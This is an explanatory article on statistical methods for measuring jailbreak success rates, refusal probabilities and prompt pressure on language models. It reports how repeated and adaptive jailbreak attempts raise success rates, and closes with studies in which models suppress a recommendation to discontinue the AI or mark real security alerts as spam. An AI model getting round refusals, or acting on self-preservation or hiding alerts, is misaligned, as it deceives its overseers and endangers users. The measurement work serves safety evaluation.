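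The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ also assumes that p stays the same across attempts. An adaptive attacker changes the prompt after each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. With the model's extended reasoning on, the reported success rates were 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. With it off, they were 0.7% and 17.5%. If every scenario had a constant 0.3% chance of success per attempt, the rate after 200 attempts would have been 45%. The reported 10.0% is far lower, even though the attacker could learn, which suggests that success was concentrated in a few scenarios.

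Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, makes this easier to check, because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In these tests, the attacker again had 200 attempts per scenario:

| Test of Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were equal |
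|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% of 8,000 | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% of 2,800 | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The rates per attempt are almost identical, but the risks look quite different. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The other 13 scenarios had none in 200 attempts each. In the coding test, the successes came from a third of the scenarios. That test includes 8,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of coding tasks, the 95% interval for the share with at least one success would run from about 19% to 49%.

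The two measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic ran the coding test on another model, Claude Mythos 5, with and without an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material for injected instructions. With the safeguard, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but a reader who saw only one measure could draw the wrong conclusion about the safeguard.

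### A formula for the growth curve

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict ASR@1000 from fewer attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for this from an assumption about how success probabilities vary between requests. In their set-up, an attempt can include generating a new version of the prompt as well as a new output. A request's success probability, θ, is therefore an average of p(x) over the prompt versions that a given jailbreak method produces.

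They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(θ) = θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The parameters a and b (α and β in the paper) set the shape. A small a means that many requests have a θ close to 0, and a small b means that many have a θ close to 1.

A request with probability θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over all requests gives the share that remain unmet after N attempts:

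1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − θ)ᴺ f(θ) dθ = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The integral is easy because multiplying the density by (1 − θ)ᴺ only replaces b with b + N. If a = 1, the result simplifies to b/(b + N). For other values, it can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

As N grows, the second bracket approaches N⁻ᵃ. The first doesn't depend on N, so it can be called c. This gives a power law:

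ASR@N ≈ 1 − cN⁻ᵃ

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of unmet requests by 10⁻ᵃ. If a is 0.16, 69% of the unmet requests remain unmet, and if a is 0.37, only 43% do. Risk therefore grows faster at large N when a is larger. (The paper's formula implies this, although the paper remarks at one point that a small exponent makes risk grow rapidly.) The exponent depends only on a because, after many attempts, the requests still unmet are mostly those with θ near 0, and a controls how many of those there are.

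### When the ranking depends on N

How quickly a jailbreak's success rate grows with repeated attempts can matter more than its success rate on the first. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1 mini, using requests from HarmBench. Based on fitted Beta distributions, ASR@1 was about 27% for one method and 15% for the other. The first method had fallen behind by N = 15, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 75% of the requests, compared with 93% for the second.

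Comparing two methods at the same number of attempts is fair, but it doesn't show that one is stronger in general. In this test, the first method is better with one attempt, and the second is better with hundreds. Reporting ASR at several values of N shows such a reversal.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To estimate a and b, Feng and colleagues sample n outputs for each request and record the number of successes, kᵢ. They then choose the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. The likelihood combines the Beta distribution with the binomial formula, so it accounts for the noise in each count.

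A simpler method substitutes each observed rate kᵢ/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and averages the results. But it assigns a probability of exactly 0 to a request that succeeded in 0 of 100 attempts, so it predicts that the request will never succeed, even after a million attempts. The Beta fit uses the other requests to estimate how many requests with no observed successes are likely to have a small positive probability of success.

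The version of the new method that worked best starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the fit only for the growth after that:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵃ

For example, if ASR@100 is 75% and a is 0.37, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.43, or about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three jailbreak methods, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They sampled 10,000 outputs per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from random subsets of 100. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The paper's introduction gives the smaller error as 1.25, but the results for the 12 combinations average to 1.66.

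In six of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, so there was little room for a prediction to be too high. The improvement was still large on the other six, where the average error was 2.5 points for the new method and 17.3 for the simpler one. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, and two were too high.

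The same formula can estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. For three combinations, the true numbers of attempts needed for a 95% ASR were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions, based on 200 outputs per request, were 466, 382 and 197.

The Beta fit also shows how much less information repeated outputs from the same request provide than outputs from different requests. For the method that ended up ahead on GPT-4.1 mini, a is 0.37 and b is 2.14. With that much variation between requests, 100 outputs from each of 159 requests estimate the average single-attempt rate only about as precisely as one output from each of 540 requests. In a simulation with 10,000 outputs in total, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely by taking about ten outputs from each of 1,000 requests. Real test sets are rarely that large. When they divided 8,000 real outputs among 40, 80 or 159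 HarmBench requests, the average prediction error hardly changed, at 2.27, 2.19 and 2.15 points respectively.

### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, however small, so the formula implies that ASR@N eventually approaches 100%. This will be wrong if the model reliably refuses some requests or if a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed:

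ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − cN⁻ᵃ)

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is hard because a request that can't succeed and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts look the same in a sample of 100.

The plain Beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations. The researchers report that in the other three, unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. They note that the predictions held up reasonably well even there, but the 6-point error came from one of these three.

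Extrapolating from a few attempts can overstate the risk. For Claude Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution that matches the rates for one and ten attempts predicts a rate of about 85% for a hundred attempts, but the reported rate was 63.0%.

### Whether growth follows a power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't constant. Under a power law, the share of unmet requests falls in a straight line on a log-log plot as the number of attempts, N, increases. For Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, Biroli found that the slope steepened from about 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 between N = 100 and N = 1,000, with no sign of settling.

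Biroli instead proposes that θ roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer requests with θ extremely close to 0 than a Beta distribution does. The hardest requests therefore need fewer samples to produce the behavior, and the exponent rises slowly with N.

The two assumptions make different predictions at large N. Biroli fitted both to data from up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests, then compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000 versions. The log-normal predictions of the unmet share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both language models tested, while the Beta predictions were off by a factor of about 1.7 on one and just under 2 on the other. On the smaller language model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice of assumption matters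 more for long extrapolations.

These experiments were limited to small models, and most of them added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than editing the text. The main judge was also inaccurate. When people checked a sample of one model's outputs, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful. But the log-normal model still predicted better when Biroli switched to a stricter judge, and when a success required both judges to agree.

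Small test sets create a separate problem at very large N. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to much faster, exponential growth. Biroli attributes this change to the limited number of requests in the test set rather than to the model. After enough attempts, every request has succeeded at least once except, perhaps, the hardest one. From then on, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly the hardest request's chance of failing every time, (1 − θ)ᴺ, divided by the number of requests, and this falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

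The two objections to the Beta model imply opposite errors. If the exponent rises with N, a Beta distribution fitted to a small sample will predict too few successes, which is consistent with the nine low predictions in Feng and colleagues' results. If some requests never succeed, the fitted distribution will predict too many, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5. There's no general correction, and the safest check is to run the full number of attempts on at least part of the test set.

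### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

So far, N has been the number of attempts at each goal. A deployed model also receives many different prompts, most of them only once, and a test of 1,000 prompts may not include the few that are most likely to cause harm. Wu and Hilton made an early attempt to estimate the probability of such rare events on randomly drawn prompts. They estimated how often small language models would choose one particular token, even when its probability was far too low to measure by ordinary sampling. They tried importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the token and then corrects for having favored them, and they also tried extrapolating from the logits on ordinary prompts. Importance sampling worked better, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

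Jones and colleagues extend the idea to more general behaviors. They look at how the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a test set of prompts, for example 1,000, and measure p for each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so any forecast score converts back to a probability below 1.
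3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of prompts in the test set that score at least as high. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of this share to the score.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. Read off the score there and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 prompts, one in a hundred scores at least −2.6 and the highest score is −2.1. The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

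| Number of prompts | Highest score expected | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | −2.1 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | −1.1 | 5% |

The most effective prompt in the test would almost never succeed, but the most effective of 100,000 would succeed in about 5% of attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the score rose by 0.4 per tenfold increase instead of 0.5, the success rate for the most effective of 100,000 would be 2.5%, and if it rose by 0.6, the rate would be 8.5%.

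The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value tends toward one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line at high levels. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores are of this type. Jones and colleagues base that choice on an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then test whether the forecasts work.

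### How accurate the forecasts are

The main experiments used prompts seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for forecasts of the highest p, and 10,000 to 500,000 for forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output. In most of these deployments, the behavior was defined as producing one specific output. Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call it the log-normal method because it gives −log p a log-normal distribution. (Biroli's model instead gives θ itself a log-normal distribution.) The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

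| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such output, with one attempt per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method does worse because ordinary prompts dominate its fit, while the risk comes from the extreme ones. It also underestimated the highest p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

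Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. But the forecasts come without a margin of error, so a developer who used the method once wouldn't know whether the result was badly wrong.

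The forecasts did better on multiple-choice questions in which the model chose between a harmful and a harmless action. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that describe the model's role and forecast the highest probability of the harmful choice. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. These errors rose to 14 and 18 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than the harmless one. Multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model does when it can act freely.

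All of these results assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption because the researchers drew both from one large collection. In practice, a developer might use prompts from a small trial release, but the people who later misuse the model may not resemble the trial's users, and they can change their prompts in response to refusals. More prompts from the trial would make the line more precise but wouldn't correct this mismatch. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' a and b describe one set of requests and one jailbreak method, and may change with either.

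The forecasts also need accurate values of p for prompts that almost never succeed. A hundred outputs per prompt can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, since both will usually produce no successes. Jones and colleagues ran one experiment with repeated sampling, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 prompts for each topic and 100 to 500 outputs per prompt. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest p would exceed 50%. They tested only topics on which the highest p among 100 prompts was below 50%, because developers would want a forecast in those cases. For most of their work, they calculated the probability of a chosen output from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that output, without sampling.

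## Reading the shift from the model's own probabilities

Sampling is an indirect way to learn a probability that the model has already computed. Researchers who can read the logits from a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) can compare two prompts with almost no noise, even if neither has ever produced the behavior. But the logits only give probabilities of tokens, so researchers still have to show that the tokens they chose track the behavior.

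### The logit difference between two answers

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and answering "Yes" would show the behavior. If "Yes" and "No" together have nearly all the probability, the log-odds of the behavior at temperature 1 are the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", as in the earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry". The pressure is the change in this difference between the two inputs.

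Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the baseline input and −1 on the other input. The odds of "Yes" have risen by a factor of e³ ≈ 20, and its probability has gone from 1.8% to 27%. That is a strong push, but "No" is still more likely on both inputs, so the model would answer "No" to both at temperature 0. At temperature 1, a single answer sampled for each input would match about 72% of the time.

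For rarer behaviors, the advantage over sampling is much larger. A logit move from −12 to −9 is the same pressure but raises the probability only from 0.0006% to 0.012%. Estimating the higher probability with a relative standard error of 20% would take about 200,000 outputs, and the lower one about 4 million, while comparing the logits takes two forward passes.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses this method on 41 open-weight models. Each model reads 192 passages that mention a start location and an end location, such as a box and a basket. The score is the log-probability of the word for the start location minus that of the word for the end location. This gives a graded result for every passage, including those where all the models would choose the same word.

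A logit difference between two answers ignores every other token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2%, "No" has 0.1% and the rest goes to refusals, the difference still favors "Yes" by two to one, although the model will almost never say it. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a method with the same limitation, in which the model can choose only among the permitted answers to a survey question. It also notes that a free reply may start with words such as "My answer is", so that the first token contains no answer. Reporting the total probability of the two answers would reveal both problems.

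### The probability of a whole output

For a longer target output y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability is a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

One forward pass over the prompt and the target together gives every term. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their forecasts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computes the log-probability of fixed replies to many prompts, and also subtracts the log-probability of the same reply with no prompt to measure how much the prompt changed it. For one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the prompts raised the average log-probability of the replies in one dataset by 97.3, to −125.7. A reply with that log-probability has less than one chance in 10⁵⁴ of being sampled, so nobody would ever see it by sampling.

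That number covers only one wording, so it is not an elicitation probability. A prompt could make one wording of a harmful answer less likely while making harmful answers in general more likely. The method works best when the behavior is producing one specific string, such as a password. An empty prompt is also a poor baseline for measuring pressure, since almost any relevant prompt makes a fitting reply more likely.

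*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a broader target, the summed probabilities of a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". The sum leaves out refusals that start differently. It also includes phrases such as "It is not accurate", which could just as well begin a helpful correction.

The probability a model assigns to a description of a behavior can be a poor guide to how the model behaves. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents tend to handle everyday tasks, measured how probable each candidate habit's written definition was as a continuation of a question, averaged per token, for four models. The most probable definition matched the agents' most common behavior in only 28.3% of cases. The same models' answers to multiple-choice questions matched it in 45.7%, although the probabilities did slightly better on a separate similarity measure (0.49 against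 0.43). The match rate for the probabilities ranged from 100% for the use of decorative symbols to 0% for several other habits.

### Persuasion scores

Some researchers measure how far a piece of text moves the whole distribution of answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, were interested in what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, for example by giving the wrong capital for a country. They define the persuasion score of a context c for a question q as

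ψ = Σₐ P(a | c, q) · log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing, and it is never negative.

Because it can't be negative, the score has no direction. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the behavior of interest. The table compares it with pressure toward complying with a request:

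| Effect of the context | Persuasion score (nats) | Change in log-odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Complying rises from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | +2.2 |
| Complying falls from 50% to 10% | 0.37 | −2.2 |
| Complying rises from 1.8% to 27% | 0.51 | +3.0 |
| Complying stays at 1%, but refusals that open with "Sorry" fall from 90% to 9% and those that open with "I" rise from 9% to 90% | 1.87 | 0 |

The last context gets by far the highest score, even though it changes only the wording of refusals. A developer who ranked prompts by persuasion score would put it at the top and could not tell the first two apart. The score is better suited to measuring how much a model relies on its context.

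Du and colleagues checked whether higher scores go with changed answers, using 122 topics and a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. On open questions, contexts that led the model to adopt their answer scored significantly higher than those that left its answer unchanged, but only for 59% of the topics. On yes-or-no questions, the figure was 34%. The researchers found this surprising and suggest that associations between particular words, such as "not" and "No", may be responsible. The score's lack of direction could also contribute, since a context that strengthens the model's original answer gets a positive score too.

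*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds a direction by choosing a target answer. Its targeted persuasion score is the distance from the model's answers to the target without the context, minus the distance with it. In the simplest version, the distance is the total probability of all the other answers. If the context changes the target's probability from p₀ to p₁, the score is (1 − p₀) − (1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₀, which is pressure on the percentage-point scale. Other versions also count shifts to answers closer to the target, so moving a film rating from 2 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 9 counts as progress toward 9.

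These scores can reveal effects that don't show up in the top answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues gave four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating. The negative review affected the rating-scale score more when it came first or last than in the middle. The ratings the models gave at temperature 0 didn't show this pattern.

Both teams use only the next token's probabilities, to save computation, and both acknowledge that this is noisy when two answers begin with the same token. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) makes the same objection to the original persuasion score and proposes a version that compares whole generated answers. The targeted score also requires a finite list of possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to free text.

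### When influences add up

It would be convenient if the effects of several prompt elements on a behavior added together. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of two very different influences do add, in log-odds. One is a series of examples in the prompt. The other is activation steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a trait by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

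Their account treats the model as though it were weighing up two hypotheses, such as whether or not to answer as a certain persona would. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Examples provide the evidence, and steering changes the starting point:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, b is the log-odds with no examples or steering, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ, α and a come from fitting the equation to data. Since 1 − α is below 1, each additional example has less effect than the one before.

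Suppose b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and the steering adds 3 to the log-odds:

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | p without steering | p with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Each row adds 3 to the log-odds, but p hardly moves at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off in an S-shaped curve. Someone who judged the first four examples by sampled answers alone would think they had done very little, when in fact they had brought the model halfway to the point where the persona takes over. That point is where the log-odds reach zero:

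N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In this example, it falls from 16 examples to 4 with steering.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as the persona would answer them, and then read its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on a new question. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation was 0.87 for traits the model already leaned toward, such as an interest in science.

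High correlations are fairly easy to get when the data run smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and the held-out cases involved the same personas as the fitted ones. The equation can't make predictions for a new persona until someone has fitted its four constants for that persona. Steering adds to the log-odds only within a limited range. When the researchers steered too strongly, answers drifted toward chance, and on one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The researchers fitted the equation to averages over many random sets of examples, and it works less well for individual prompts. Almost all the tests involved a choice between two words, so it isn't clear that influences add up the same way when a model writes at length or acts as an agent.

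Oyama and colleagues found a looser kind of additivity for whole replies. They added a request for step-by-step reasoning to each prompt, repeated the prompt, or did both. Doing both changed the replies' log-probabilities by roughly the sum of the two separate changes.

### The first token as a sign of refusal

Researchers often measure refusal by the opening word of the response, because refusing isn't a choice between "Yes" and "No". For instance, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares the logits of words such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot" with those of words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step".

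Several results seem to support this shortcut. *SDialog* (2025) reports that the first token of Llama 3 8B's reply to harmful requests is "I" with an average probability of 0.95, while the probability is spread more evenly across tokens for harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) sampled replies to questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of Qwen3 8B's refusals and 0.8% of its other replies.

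These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so replies that begin with "I" were more likely to be counted. Refusals were also rare, so even if only a small share of the other replies had a refusal opening, they could be a large part of all replies with one. The researchers' counts imply that about 13% of the Llama replies with a refusal opening, and about 40% of the Qwen ones, were not refusals.

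In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) trained a simple classifier on first-token probabilities and reached accuracies of 97% to nearly 100% across seven models. But they labeled each conversation by its type of prompt. A harmful request counted as a refusal whether or not the model refused it, so the result shows that first-token probabilities can be used to identify the type of request. Some harmless requests also had probabilities close to those of the refusals, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" when there was no sentence, presumably because the model opened by explaining that it couldn't help, much as it would in a refusal.

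A better test compares the probabilities with labels for the full outputs. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for Llama 3.2 3B, using the log-probability of "I can't" and labeled replies to 11,000 prompts. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. But in pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused prompt had the higher log-probability only about 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing). Replies that redirect the user or answer only part of the request also counted as refusals, and these often won't begin with "I can't".

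The opening word can mislead in several ways:

- **The refusal comes later.** In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) displays, "sorry" is the third token and the first word of the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" have the same first token.
- **The same opening has several uses.** *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* counts "As" as a sign of refusal in Qwen3 8B. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) links it to replies in which the model hedges because it doesn't know the answer.
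- **The opening may be mostly style.** According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B puts a probability of 0.995 on its favorite first token when solving math problems. Forcing it to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it got the right answer.
- **The model changes course.** Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, describe a reply that opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complied. In another reply, the "I" was a Roman numeral.

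Kumar and Ahuja also took pairs in which a model refused a plain request but complied with a jailbroken version, and checked how often the two replies began with the same word. They did in 10.0% of 1,018 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5% of 1,504 pairs for Gemma 2 2B. Kumar and Ahuja consider the shortcut acceptable because the failures are uncommon and fall mostly on a few predictable types of jailbreak. But this concentration is a serious problem for measuring pressure. On those jailbreaks, the first token may show little or no pressure even though the model has gone from refusing to complying, so a ranking of jailbreaks by first-token probability would badly underrate them.

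*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* calls an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee", and reports a judge's verdicts on full outputs alongside the first-token rate. Using both measures seems right. Token probabilities can screen thousands of prompts with little compute. Sampling a smaller number of outputs from both the baseline input and the input under study can then show whether a given probability corresponds to the same rate of the behavior for both.

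### Forcing the answer into one token

Multiple-choice evaluations have had the same problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability was often not the one that instruction-tuned models chose in their written answers, and warned against relying on first-token probabilities where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also less sensitive than first-token probabilities to changes in how the question was presented, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text.

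Telling the model to reply with a single letter makes the first token the answer, but it also pushes the model away from refusing. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly but usually refused to answer when no options were given. The probability that a reply opened with a refusal was about 0.5 with just the question and the options, and about 0.05 when the instruction to give only a letter was added, an odds ratio of roughly 19 against refusing. That is about as large as the push from −4 to −1 in the earlier example. A measurement made in this format may therefore miss refusals that would occur in ordinary use, even if the baseline input has the same format.

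### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning, not the answer. To avoid this, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning block, and Epifantsev and colleagues switched reasoning off. Both groups therefore measured how the models respond without reasoning, and the same models could refuse more or less often when they reason.

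With reasoning on, the elicitation probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

p(x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(behavior | x, r)

where r is one possible piece of reasoning. Suppose 30% of the possible reasoning leads to a 99% chance of complying, and the other 70% leads to a 1% chance. The elicitation probability is then about 30%, but reading the probabilities after any one piece of reasoning would give either 99% or 1%. Researchers would have to sample many pieces of reasoning to estimate the average, which gives up much of the savings from reading probabilities.

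### Access to the probabilities

Anyone with enough computing power can read every logit of an open-weight model. For closed models, users can read only the probabilities the company exposes. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing models' outputs, lists token probabilities as available for OpenAI's models and for Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onward. Anthropic's models are not on the list.

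A company that provides probabilities may provide them only for the most likely tokens. Kainan and Zychlinski could get only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A token missing from that list can be no more probable than the twentieth. If the token of interest is missing on the baseline input but present on the input under study, a researcher can still calculate a minimum for the pressure. This minimum can be quite informative, because a model that strongly favors one opening gives the others very little probability. In Gemma 4 31B, the twentieth most likely first token has an average probability of only 0.00003%.

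Scoring a whole target output is harder because the researcher has to supply the text and read the probability of each token in it, which isn't possible if the interface returns probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated. When reasoning can't be turned off, as in GPT-6 Astra, even a full set of probabilities for the answer's first token would hold only for the particular reasoning that came before it.

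## Experiments that vary the input and hold the rest fixed

The simplest controlled experiment compares a model's behavior in one scenario with and without one part of the prompt, such as a threat to replace the model. The result may hold only for that scenario. The same threat might matter more when the model also has a goal to protect, or less when a person will review its work, and testing every such combination soon requires too many pairs of prompts to be practical.

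### Varying twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues used a factorial design, which varies many parts of the input at once. They built 11 test environments that each give a model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, it filters email and can mark a real security alert as spam.

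For every run, software chose the values of up to 12 factors randomly and independently. The researchers call six of these factors strategic, because they should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals. The strategic factors are whether the prompt gives the model a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, whether the model faces a threat, whether people will review its actions, whether misbehavior would achieve its purpose, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six are instructions about misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, irrelevant filler, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning. The researchers collected 628,653 outputs from 23 models.

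Because the values are chosen independently, each output helps answer all 12 questions. The runs with a threat and the runs without one have, on average, the same mix of goals, instructions and dates, so a difference between the two groups comes from the threat. That difference is also averaged over many versions of each environment, so it is less likely to depend on one odd detail.

To estimate all the effects together, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

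P(behavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here Fᵢ is the value of factor i in a given run, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount it adds to the log-odds. The intercept b is separate for each pair of model and environment, which lets the regression combine pairs with different starting rates without the distortion that comes from averaging the rates first. Changing a factor from one value to another multiplies the odds of the behavior by e raised to the difference between the two coefficients. For example, if the coefficient is 0.35 with a goal conflict and −0.35 without one, the difference is 0.7 and the odds ratio is e^0.7 ≈ 2. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time without the conflict would do so about 9.5% of the time with it.

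Many pairs of model and environment produced no misbehavior, so the researchers used a Bayesian version that starts by assuming each coefficient is probably close to 0 and moves away from 0 only as far as the data justify. When there are few data, the estimate mostly reflects this assumption. That happened for six of the 23 models, which the researchers left out of one of their main comparisons.

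The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. The researchers tested only a few exceptions, all involving whether misbehavior would achieve its purpose, and found nothing significant. It is therefore still unknown whether a threat has more effect on a model that also has a goal. The researchers also checked the fit for a few pairs of model and environment by sampling 30 outputs from each of many combinations. An extended equation that included details specific to each environment captured roughly half of the predictable variation on average, and in many cases the 12 factors alone captured much less.

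### Which factors had the largest effects

Four factors had the largest average effects: giving the model a goal, a conflict between that goal and what people want, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about whether to act independently or consult people. When a goal or goal conflict had a large effect on a model in a given environment, it raised the rate of misbehavior 92% of the time, while threats had less consistent effects.

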